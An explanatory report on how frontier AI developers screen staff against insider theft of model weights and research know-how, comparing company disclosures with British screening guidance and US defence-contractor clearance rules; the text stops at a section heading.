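# Staff vetting at frontier AI developers: what companies disclose, what outsiders propose and what the law allows

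## What is staff screening, and which insider risks is it meant to reduce?

Staff screening, or vetting, means checking a person's identity, history, ties and conduct before an employer gives them access to something valuable. Some employers repeat the checks later. Governments screen people who will handle classified information, and banks screen people who will handle money. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), now face the same problem. Rival firms and foreign states want what these companies hold, and staff need access to it to do their jobs.

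Here, an insider is an employee or contractor whose authorised access could be used for theft or sabotage, with or without their knowledge. Screening is one of several defences against insiders, and it works far better against some kinds than others.

### What a frontier developer has to protect

A developer's most concentrated asset is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how developers could secure weights and gave an economic reason for the concern, which is that the weights condense everything that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models from 2023. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal,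 and the hardware to run it. Weights are easier to protect because the file runs to terabytes, which gives a company some chance of noticing a copy being taken out, and because most people who use a model at work need only to send it queries, not to read the file.

Research know-how is harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights broadly as the new methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better or cheaper to build and run. These insights sit in code, design documents, chat threads and researchers' heads. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code and others fit into a few sentences, and there is no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. In the study's example, an overheard phone call could have given away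 the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later builds, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Another insider risk involves the systems that control access to everything else, including passwords, encryption keys, permission lists and the code that enforces them. RAND puts attacks on these systems in their own category, which includes hidden flaws in the access software and theft of the secret keys it depends on. An engineer who maintains such a system may need neither, because he can grant access himself. Someone with permission to change training code or data could also tamper with a model without stealing anything.

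Companies can partly choose how widely all this circulates among their staff. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read the code could also see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights.

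### Why legitimate access defeats defences against outsiders

Firewalls, passwords and locked doors are meant to keep out people who don't have permission to enter, but insiders already have it. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, add that insiders understand the organisation and its security arrangements and often have authority over colleagues. (Martin once headed the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure.) They think insiders could do the most harm when recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state.

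RAND's scale of attackers shows roughly how much access helps an insider. It puts a lone insider in the same class as ten experienced security professionals with several months, up to $1 million and their own attack infrastructure. The insider has much less money and skill, but a company must invest about as much to defend itself against either.

These are expert judgements, not counts of incidents. RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 study, only two of them specialists in insider threats. The interviewees disagreed widely about how feasible attacks through human sources are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve serious effort. The 2026 study drew on 20 experts, and participants in its workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning attacks that work by influencing people, as the top threat. Public records cannot settle whether they are right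 because, as the officials RAND consulted pointed out, most operations by well-resourced states never come to light.

### The steps of screening

*Employment Screening* (2023), a guide from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) for operators of critical infrastructure, describes the usual sequence of screening steps. American law sets its own limits on several of these steps, but the reasoning behind them is the same anywhere.

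**Identity and work authorisation.** NPSA advises employers to verify identity first, which makes sense because every later check is a search under a name. The employer compares a photographic document with the person's face and confirms their address from another source. This can expose an impostor or a forged document, but it can miss a genuine passport that someone obtained with a false birth certificate. Birth certificates may have few or no security features. A check on nationality and immigration status then establishes whether the person may lawfully do the job, but neither check shows what they intend to do once hired.

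**Records.** Next the employer compares the application with outside records of convictions, qualifications and past jobs. NPSA regards this step as a test of character, because an applicant who hides a conviction or invents a degree has shown a willingness to deceive. British Standard 7858, which many private employers in Britain use, calls for at least three years of history with no unverified gap longer than 31 days. It allows the employer to finish screening up to 12 weeks after the person starts work, or 16 weeks for histories of more than five years. A new employee could copy a great deal in that time, and NPSA recommends finishing before the first day where possible. A more basic limit is that records contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down, so the employer cannot use them to tell a person who has never stolen anything from a thief whom nobody has caught.

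In its shorter guide, NPSA asks employers to have referees confirm a candidate's employment and attendance and, if possible, give an assessment of the person. An interview lets the employer ask about gaps and inconsistencies, and expecting one encourages candidates to fill in the form honestly. References and interviews can both turn up leads that aren't in any database. But referees know only the conduct they saw, and a practised liar can prepare for an interview.

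**Foreign ties and finances.** Employers check these more to find ways someone could be pressured than to find past misconduct. Martin and Mercer list large debts, a pattern of suspicious travel, and known association with criminals or other hostile parties as reasons to trust an applicant less. The British government's baseline standard for civil servants requires a reasonable account of any stay abroad of six months or more in the previous three years. Debts and relatives in authoritarian countries are real vulnerabilities, though many honest people have them. RAND notes that an adversary can threaten a target's family as well as the target. Some employers also use psychological assessments, but the personality traits that Martin and Mercer name (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) are associated with only a slightly higher risk of harmful behaviour, so they are weak evidence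 about any one person.

**Adjudication.** Someone must then weigh the findings and grant or refuse access. NPSA says most checks need no interpretation because the information is either true or false. For the rest, such as a poor credit report, it advises employers to agree in advance what they will treat as unacceptable. An outside firm may carry out the checks, but the employer keeps the final decision and the risk. According to Martin and Mercer, practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable signs that a person is becoming an insider. An adjudicator can therefore apply a rule consistently without any assurance that it identifies the right people.

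The depth of screening should depend on the job. NPSA's lowest tier covers identity, the right to work and a criminal-record form that the applicant fills in. The middle tier adds an official criminal-record disclosure, qualifications, a reference from the latest employer and a media search. Only the top tier includes financial enquiries and fuller confirmation of past employment, including reasons for leaving. At an AI developer, the few people who can read the weights or change permissions would be obvious candidates for the top tier. Algorithmic insights fit the scheme less well, because many engineers need them for ordinary work. People also tend to accumulate access as they change jobs within a company, which security staff call privilege creep, so a check that suited someone's first role may be too shallow for a later one.

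### Four kinds of insider

NPSA says the purpose of screening is to detect applicants who intend harm and refuse them the job. Such applicants are only one of four groups of insiders that its predecessor, CPNI (2021), distinguished. The others are existing staff whom a third party recruits or coerces, existing staff who act on their own initiative, and former staff. Applicants who intend harm can be further divided by whether they apply under their own names, which helps in judging what a hiring check can do.

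A planted applicant is a real person with real qualifications who works for an adversary. In what RAND calls candidate placement, the adversary employs and trains people before they apply and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive posts. This is expensive, but many organisations select on similar criteria, so the adversary need not prepare each person for one particular company. A hiring check could catch such a person by finding a concealed relationship or inconsistencies in their employment history. But the adversary knows roughly what the employer will check, and if the candidate has a true name, an earned degree and a clean record, there is very little for the employer to find.

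Screening works best against applicants who use a false identity. Their deception depends entirely on documents and a life history that the employer can test, and one failed test is enough to stop the hire. An employer who accepts photocopies, or never compares the identity document with the applicant's face, loses most of this advantage.

A check at hiring cannot detect an adversary's later attempt to recruit or coerce an employee. At most, it can reveal some of the weaknesses that an adversary might use, such as debt. RAND describes two main routes. The first is bribery or unwitting cooperation. The adversary can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target's convictions, for example by telling an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a scheme that would supposedly slow it down. The second is extortion. Adversaries often create the material for it themselves, by persuading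 someone to commit a small breach and then threatening to expose it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add seduction as a third route.

The last kind of insider acts from grievance or belief, with no outside party needed. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) lists revenge and ideology as motives alongside money and fear, and several of its risk factors are the company's own failings: poor management, ineffective grievance procedures and a weak security culture. A background check on an applicant cannot detect a grievance that develops after hiring. Strong opinions may be visible at hiring, but very few people who hold them go on to steal anything. This kind of insider also overlaps with the recruited employee, since an adversary can find a resentful or idealistic employee and encourage that resentment or belief.

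Most known insiders turned after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer, and deliberate infiltration is less common. If known cases are representative, a hiring check cannot catch most insiders. But Martin and Mercer also note that capable insiders work covertly and the best may never be found. A trained infiltrator is presumably better at avoiding detection than a disgruntled engineer, so known cases probably undercount infiltrators. An infiltrator also has a capable sponsor from the start, so a single one could do more damage than several employees acting alone.

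Some leaks fall outside all four kinds. RAND notes that a large share of insider risk comes from people who make mistakes without meaning harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe elicitation, in which a friendly stranger at a conference steers a researcher into explaining something confidential. They count former employees as a separate risk because those employees take their knowledge with them. RAND also lists attacks on the organisation instead of the individual, which vetting engineers does not address. For example, an investor could make an investment that looks innocent and later use it to demand access.

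### How screening differs from access limits and monitoring

Screening is used to decide whom to trust. Access limits restrict the damage a trusted person could do, and monitoring is used to detect signs that someone is doing it. The US Office of Personnel Management uses a broader definition of vetting, quoted in a RAND guide for applicants, that covers the period from hiring through a person's whole federal service. Martin and Mercer distinguish "pre-trust" measures, such as background checks, which come before a person gets access, from "in-trust" measures, which come afterwards. The in-trust measures are confidential channels for reporting worries about a colleague, software that flags unusual behaviour on a network, and tools that block the transfer of sensitive data.

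Unlike screening, access limits do not require anyone to predict which employees will turn against the company. An employee who cannot copy the weights cannot hand them over, whether he is a plant, a blackmail victim or careless. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter access controls after federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of planting a recording device. But Martin and Mercer warn that a determined insider can usually find a way round such limits, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to a newer gap, in which a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show an employee material that he has no permission to open.

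The balance between the three defences depends on the asset. A company can lock model weights behind an interface and watch for large transfers, so a hiring mistake need not expose them. If the asset is an idea that researchers must understand to do their work, the company can reduce the number of people who know it, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation (dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it) their central principle. But network tools cannot detect those people sharing the idea in conversation, so the company depends on its judgement of them.

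## What have frontier AI companies said about how they vet their staff?

Frontier AI developers have said little publicly about how they vet staff, and most of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. It consists of a privacy notice, a stock-market filing, short statements to newspapers and some job advertisements. Anonymous sources have told reporters much more.

Of these sources, a company's own policy or securities filing deserves the most trust, because lawyers review the wording and a company that misleads investors can face legal consequences. A press statement is on the record but usually too vague to disprove. A job advertisement shows what work a company wants done, but it is weaker evidence that anyone is doing it. Unnamed insiders often give the most detail, but readers cannot judge how much they saw or why they are talking.

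### Anthropic

The most specific document is Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers applicants, employees and contractors in the United States. Once Anthropic has decided to offer someone a job, it may check them against public or government databases before making the formal offer. It may also verify past jobs and qualifications, partly by contacting referees, and search lists of people under sanctions and of politically exposed persons (people whose public position makes bribery a greater risk). It may run a basic criminal-record check where the role calls for one and the law allows it. Each person gets one or more of these checks "depending on the nature of your role", but the policy does not specify which checks apply to which roles.

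This is close to the middle of the three British tiers described earlier. The list does not include a credit report, enquiries into foreign travel or relatives abroad, or a review of social media. Anthropic's stated reasons for the checks are suitability for the job, financial crime, bad publicity and unlawful behaviour; it does not mention espionage. It collects financial details such as salary and bank account, but for payroll and legal duties. It collects nationality and country of birth to establish who has the right to work and to meet its obligations to government authorities and under government contracts.

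Anthropic reserves much wider powers over current staff. As far as the law permits, it may monitor everything they create, send, download, receive or store on its systems. It collects access logs and records of uploads and downloads, and may use precise location data to protect its sites and systems.

Thirteen months after the date on that policy, Anthropic described its practice in stronger terms. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which the company said it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The two accounts need not conflict, since Anthropic may have tightened its checks in between, or it may check a few people more deeply than a notice written for every applicant would show. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because "strict" has no agreed meaning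 and the published checks are fairly ordinary.

The company was more candid about the threat in its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made before its shares began trading in November 2026. In a passage that Constantin quotes, Anthropic wrote that it had been and expected to be "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. The use of false identities had already happened, unlike the hypothetical dangers that companies have good reason to list in such filings, since an investor who was warned is less likely to win a lawsuit. The quoted passage does not include the number of attempts or whether any succeeded. Hiring checks are best at catching false identities, so Anthropic could have detected these applicants and still missed a spy who applied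 under his own name.

Anthropic has also recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, according to the Financial Times, which cited a person familiar with the company's plans. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes one advertisement for such a post. The investigator would follow up technical alerts, run cases from start to finish, work out whether outsiders were targeting particular employees, and conduct "sensitive interviews" with staff. Candidates must be able to use Claude, Anthropic's own model, to speed up the work. None of these duties involves vetting applicants, which suggests that the company treats screening and investigation as separate jobs, though one advertisement is not enough to establish this.

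### Which insiders Anthropic's security standard left out

Anthropic has also addressed the risk from insiders in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The policy's ASL-3 security level was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. At that level, Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights. The potential attackers it named included its own employees and outsiders such as hacktivists.

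The early versions of ASL-3 already made an exception for states that target Anthropic specifically, for example by compromising an insider. In May 2025, version 2.2 added a much larger exception. It defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone with standing access to "systems that process model weights", or with the right to ask for temporary access to them. Everyone else was a basic insider. The standard covered basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, so Anthropic could meet it even if an engineer with access to those systems could steal the weights.

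The label "sophisticated" is misleading because it depends entirely on access. It covers a junior engineer who can request an hour on the right machine but not a trained intelligence officer working in the finance department.

This line has a reasonable defence. ASL-3 addresses the danger that a small group of terrorists might obtain a model, and such a group is much less able than a state to place or recruit someone among the few engineers who handle weights. Anthropic could also have controls on those engineers without promising that the controls would hold, and its policy called for an insider-risk programme even at the level below ASL-3. But the defence is weaker against an employee who steals weights without working for the final user. Someone who did so for money or out of conviction could pass them to anyone, and a published copy would reach terrorists too. The company was relying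 on the honesty of the people with the most access, and on whatever it did to test that honesty.

The definition also leaves unclear whether the exception covers data-centre staff. Developers often run their models in cloud companies' data centres, where some staff can reach the machines but have no permission to read the weights. If "access to systems" includes these staff, the exception extended to people whom Anthropic neither hires nor screens. If it means authorised access to the weights, the standard was supposed to withstand an attack by data-centre staff, a demanding commitment. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic treated suppliers separately from its workforce and required itself to document how models at a partner's site would meet the standard.

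METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, still listed version 2.2 as Anthropic's policy in December 2025. Anthropic revised the policy again in February 2026, so the definition is evidence of the company's rule in 2025 and may not be its current one.

### OpenAI

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "enhanced vetting of staff" and stricter control of sensitive information, citing several unnamed people close to the company. This account comes from SiliconANGLE's summary, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which does not specify whether OpenAI was checking more records, vetting more people or repeating checks more often.

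Much more is public about OpenAI's access limits than about its staff vetting. OpenAI put projects, including the development of its o1 model, under a system it called tenting, in which only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. The company also required fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratories, blocked unapproved internet connections from internal systems, and disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks.

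The unnamed people said the work sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. That is an odd reason to vet staff, because anyone can collect a chatbot's answers by using it as a customer, and background checks on OpenAI's engineers would not have prevented that. Perhaps the episode made managers take foreign rivals more seriously.

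OpenAI has also hired people who used to do this work for the government. Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became its global head of corporate security in August 2025. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that the company had also hired from the CIA, and that its offices now had turnstiles, "tented spaces" and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board. OpenAI therefore has people who know how governments vet staff, but these appointments are not evidence that it vets its own staff the same way.

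Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays a 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed some of the insider-risk staff who protected model weights and other secrets. OpenAI confirmed this and said it needed to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew. Its job advertisements are consistent with that explanation. In early 2024, Huxiu reports, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. By November 2026 it was advertising for a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The investigator would run investigations lasting months, using system logs, forensic evidence and interviews, and would also examine suppliers. The clearance requirement means that the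 government has already vetted the investigator, but it doesn't indicate whether the people under investigation have been vetted.

A Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in November 2026, weeks after an OpenAI engineer was arrested over a hidden recording device, is much less flattering. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had begun warning about security before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. They argued that controls were loose enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to get sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Besides the shared code repository, the five pointed to research documents that OpenAI had kept on GitHub, a code-storage service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

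One earlier episode gives some support to these complaints. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI staff forum and took details of AI designs. The company told employees in April but not the public or the police, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and that executives saw no link to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, afterwards wrote to the board that the company's protection against foreign theft was far from adequate. Huxiu recounts the breach in an article about insiders, but the hacker was an outsider whom stricter hiring would not have stopped.

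Responding to the Reuters account, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said that the company was among the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invested heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". The company and one of the five sources said it had since restricted access to sensitive work. Two people told Reuters that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had taken charge of securing internal systems, and one said he had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August.

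The complaints and the reply are both about who had access to what. As reported in the story, none of the five said that OpenAI had hired someone it should have turned away, and the company did not defend its hiring checks. The main public evidence about screening at OpenAI is therefore the "enhanced vetting" of July 2025, which rests on unnamed people and a two-word description.

### Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Chinese developers

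The Financial Times reported that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies premises in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval before a visit. This is a strict access limit for a technology company. It protects conversations and whiteboards, which network controls do not cover, but it offers no protection against the people who work inside. The newspaper did not report how Meta chooses them.

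The main public documents from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are their safety frameworks, which describe how each company will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. METR found twelve developers with such a framework in December 2025. Eleven of them, including these four companies and Meta, had made some commitment to secure model weights, with stronger protection for more dangerous models. Such a commitment may lead to personnel checks, but it leaves the company to decide how to secure the weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have company-wide hiring rules that may well apply to AI staff, but the frameworks do not show whether people with access to weights face any further checks.

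METR's list included no Chinese developers. A company can vet its staff closely without publishing a safety framework, so their absence is not evidence that Chinese companies vet less.

### How many people the companies have hired to look for insiders

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites hiring figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, that Reuters compiled in November 2026. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

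It is unclear whether Revelio counted people hired or posts advertised. Ma describes people hired, but Huxiu, which gives the same numbers for the two AI developers, uses a general Chinese word for recruitment that can also cover advertised but unfilled posts. If the figures are advertisements, the number of people at work could be a good deal smaller, particularly if demand exceeds the supply of experienced candidates, as Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters.

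"Counterintelligence" is also a loose category. One of Anthropic's two advertisements is for the internal-risk investigator, and the other is for an engineer who would track foreign hacking groups and write software to detect them. Both jobs could plausibly count as counterintelligence, but only the first is about staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have also grown quickly, so some of the increase may just reflect their size. The figures support the conclusion that each company more than doubled this kind of hiring within a year, but they don't measure how thoroughly either one screens applicants.

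The table gathers the main disclosures and grades each by the kind of source behind it.

| Company | What has come out | Kind of source | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Job history, sanctions and basic criminal checks that vary by role; wide powers to monitor its systems | Own policy | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Applicants have used false identities; outsiders may pressure staff | Securities filing | Constantin |
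| Anthropic | "Strict" vetting, access controls, insider-risk monitoring | Press statement | Constantin |
| Anthropic | Investigator to handle alerts and interview staff | Job advertisement | Huxiu |
| OpenAI | Enhanced vetting, tented projects, fingerprint access | Unnamed insiders | SiliconANGLE |
| OpenAI | Dismissal of some insider-risk staff | Press statement | Zafar |
| OpenAI | Senior investigator with a security clearance | Job advertisement | Huxiu |
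| OpenAI | Years of internal warnings about loose access | Unnamed insiders | AsiaOne |
| OpenAI | Separate, restricted repositories for much of its most sensitive work | Press statement | AsiaOne |
| Meta | AI laboratory in a building closed to other staff | Unnamed insiders | Constantin |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | Commitments to secure model weights | Own policy | METR |
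| Chinese developers | None on the list of published frameworks | No disclosure | METR |

### What the companies leave out

None of these disclosures show which staff get which checks. Unlike the others, Anthropic names the kinds of record it may consult, but its disclosure does not show whether an engineer with access to model weights faces a deeper check than a recruiter. The companies also give no interval for repeating checks, so an employer might have only a clean record from 2021 for someone who has since moved to a far more sensitive job.

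The companies also don't say how many people fail their checks. That figure alone would be hard to interpret, because a developer that turned away one applicant in a hundred might have a weak check, an honest pool of applicants, or a reputation that keeps dishonest people from applying. It would be more useful if companies also gave their reasons, since a false degree and a relative in Beijing are very different grounds for refusal.

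The last thing missing from the companies' statements is any right of appeal. Anthropic tells applicants and staff that they may see the personal data it holds on them and have errors corrected, where the law gives them that right. This could help someone whom a database has confused with a criminal of the same name, but it doesn't give people whose records are accurate a way to challenge the conclusion the company drew from them.

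### Whether they should publish more

The best argument for secrecy is that applicants who mean harm would read whatever a company published and prepare for it. A state that knew an employer checked the past five years could make sure its candidate's record was clean for that long, and if it knew how much debt worries an adjudicator, it could keep its recruit's debt below that level. A rejected applicant might also sue on the ground that the company had broken its own published rules. Companies also compete hard for researchers, some of whom might choose whichever employer listed fewer questions.

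But the first of these points applies mostly to thresholds and methods of detection. The broad outline of a check is hard to hide from a state, because every applicant goes through it, employers usually have to ask permission before they buy a background report, and a state could send someone to apply. The British government publishes the outline of its baseline check for civil servants and still relies on it.

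Secrecy also has drawbacks. Investors and governments that depend on these companies cannot compare their vetting, so a developer with weak checks can call them strict without consequence. Staff do not know what their employer may hold against them, which matters more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over its rules on sensitive information. Companies also lose some deterrence, because people with something to hide may not apply to a company they know will check.

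On balance, the companies could safely publish much more than they do. They could disclose which groups of staff they check, what kinds of record they use, how often they repeat the checks and how someone can contest a refusal. This would tell a capable spy little that they could not already find out. The thresholds, the warning signs that investigators look for and the details of individual cases are better kept private. An outside auditor could examine those under a duty of confidence and report only whether the company does what it claims.

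## How are defence contractors' employees screened?

Defence contractors, like AI developers, employ engineers who need secrets to do their jobs, and foreign states want those secrets. The American system for screening these engineers is far more detailed than anything an AI company has published. A contractor nominates an employee, but the government investigates the person and makes the main decision, which is whether to grant a security clearance. A clearance makes the employee eligible to see classified information.

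The federal regulation 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), sets out the contractor's duties. Suppose a small company making satellite parts wants to put one of its engineers on a classified contract.

### The company needs a clearance first

A defence contractor's employees cannot see classified material until the government has granted the company a facility clearance, which is a finding that the company is eligible for access. A company cannot apply for its own clearance, so a government agency that needs the work, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it.

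Under Part 117, the company must be organised under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Three of its officials need clearances too: a senior manager who is accountable for security, a facility security officer who supervises it, and an official who runs the insider-threat programme. At a small firm, one person may hold more than one of these posts.

The government also examines foreign ownership, control or influence over the company. It asks whether a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to sway the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt a classified contract. Officials consider the size of the foreign stake, whether a foreign government backs it, and any record of espionage against American targets.

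The remedy depends on the kind of foreign influence. If a foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director, the board may only need to pass a resolution naming the shareholder and certifying that it will have no access to classified information. If the influence comes from a loan or foreign customers, the company may have to end the loan, find other income or move the classified work to a separate site. These rules address RAND's concern that an investor could use a stake in the company to demand access.

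### Sponsorship and the SF-86

Once the company has its own clearance, it must determine that the engineer's access is essential to the contract. It must limit its requests to the minimum number of people, and it may not use them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". It therefore cannot have its whole workforce vetted in case it wins more classified work, or to learn more about its staff. It can start the process before the engineer's first day only if she has accepted a written offer and will begin work within 45 days of being cleared.

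The engineer shows original or certified proof of citizenship, gives her fingerprints and fills in the SF-86, the government's questionnaire for national security positions. It covers past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental health conditions.

Her company's security officer reads the form before it goes to the government, but only to check that it is complete. He may not share the answers with anyone else in the company or use them for any other purpose, and he must tell her so in writing. This probably makes people more willing to answer honestly about things like debts or a night in jail. A private employer that runs its own checks would have to set similar limits itself.

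### The investigation and interim access

The government runs a shallower investigation for access to information classified as Confidential or Secret, and a deeper one for Top Secret information and the most sensitive intelligence. Investigators use automated record searches wherever they can to verify the form and find what it leaves out, and they hold interviews where the case requires them. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a guide for people applying to intelligence agencies, also lists a credit report, a check of federal agencies' records and, at some agencies, a psychological or medical examination. Some agencies can require a lie-detector test too, which most private employers cannot do.

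Most of these checks resemble those a careful private employer makes. The government's main advantage is its access to secret intelligence. For example, its investigators may know that a businessman an applicant met abroad works for a foreign intelligence service, which no commercial background-check firm could find out.

The engineer may not have to wait for the result. The government can grant her temporary access while the investigation continues if it has no information that calls her eligibility into question. This access normally lasts no more than a year and excludes some material. For example, an interim Secret clearance does not cover nuclear weapons data. If something worrying turns up, the government can withdraw this access, and she cannot appeal. Interim access carries the same risk as the British practice of letting people start work before screening ends, but the government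 has looked for obvious problems first.

### How an adjudicator weighs foreign relatives and debts

A government adjudicator then decides the engineer's case under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints. SEAD 4 contains thirteen guidelines, each about one source of concern:

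- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- personal conduct, criminal conduct and sexual behaviour;
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions;
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities.

Each guideline lists facts that could disqualify someone and facts that could mitigate the concern. Adjudicators consider the whole person rather than adding up points. They look at how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether the conduct is likely to happen again and whether someone could use it to put pressure on the person. One serious problem can be enough for a refusal, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. This is a much stricter standard than a criminal court's, where doubt favours the accused.

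Suppose the engineer has a brother abroad. Under the foreign influence guideline, the adjudicator asks whether she might feel torn between his interests and those of the United States, or whether someone could use him to manipulate her. The adjudicator considers the brother's work and the country, particularly whether its government is known to target Americans for secrets. If he teaches at a school in Canada, she is unlikely ever to have to choose between him and her duty, but if he works for a ministry in a country that spies heavily on the United States, their relationship becomes a serious concern.

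Under the guideline, her ties to the United States can still outweigh this concern if they are so deep and long-standing that she would resolve a conflict in the country's favour. It also helps her case if her foreign contacts are casual and infrequent, or if she reported them promptly. But an adjudicator can only estimate what she would do if a foreign service threatened her brother. The rule on doubt matters most in cases like this, because it requires the adjudicator to refuse clearance when the evidence is balanced.

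Under financial considerations, money problems are a concern because someone who needs money may be tempted to sell secrets, and because unpaid debts may be a sign of poor self-control or unwillingness to follow rules. Unexplained wealth is also a concern, since it could be the proceeds of espionage. If the engineer owes $40,000 because of a medical emergency and is keeping to a repayment plan, two of the mitigating conditions apply: the cause was largely beyond her control, and she has acted responsibly. Neither condition applies if she owes the same amount from gambling and has hidden the losses.

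Those mitigating facts reduce the worry about character more than the worry about temptation, because an honest person who owes $40,000 still needs the money. A repayment plan makes the need less urgent but does not remove it. In effect, the guideline treats how people handle a debt as better evidence than its size.

Lying about a problem can hurt an applicant more than the problem itself. Deliberately leaving a relevant fact off the form is a separate ground for concern under the personal conduct guideline, and refusing to answer investigators truthfully normally leads to being denied a clearance. If the engineer corrected an omission before anyone confronted her with it, that would count in her favour.

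### What cleared employees must report

After granting the clearance, the government expects the engineer to keep it informed. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), summarises the reporting duties of everyone with access to classified information. In its *Industrial Security Letter* (2021), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most contractors, explained how these duties apply to company staff.

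The engineer must report any unofficial contact with someone she knows or suspects to be from a foreign intelligence service, and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy. She may also have to report exchanging personal information with a foreign national, though not normally after a chat with a stranger on a train. DCSA narrowed this requirement to cases where she knows the person's name and nationality, gives them information that is not public, and expects to be in touch again.

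SEAD 3 requires a contractor's employee to submit an itinerary and get approval before a private trip abroad, but approval doesn't usually involve anyone deciding whether she should go. DCSA treats the trip as approved once she has given her company the itinerary and the company has reported the trip and sent her standard safety advice. If US intelligence regards her destination as a particular threat, the company must also have arranged a briefing. She must report any changes to the itinerary within five business days of returning.

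She must also report an arrest, a bankruptcy, a debt more than 120 days overdue, or treatment for alcohol or drug use. If she has a Top Secret clearance, she must report foreign bank accounts and property, a marriage, a foreign roommate and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more as well. An AI company would need to change the $10,000 rule, because a routine sale of shares could bring in far more than that.

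Cleared employees must also report certain behaviour by cleared colleagues, such as heavy drinking, unexplained wealth or unwillingness to follow security rules. ODNI justifies this partly by past failures, because after several espionage cases co-workers said they had noticed unusual behaviour but did not know how to report it or to whom. Those cases also show that people who pass a government investigation can still spy. A drawback of the duty to report is that someone who is depressed or drinking too much may hide it from colleagues who would have to report it.

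### The company's own insider-threat programme

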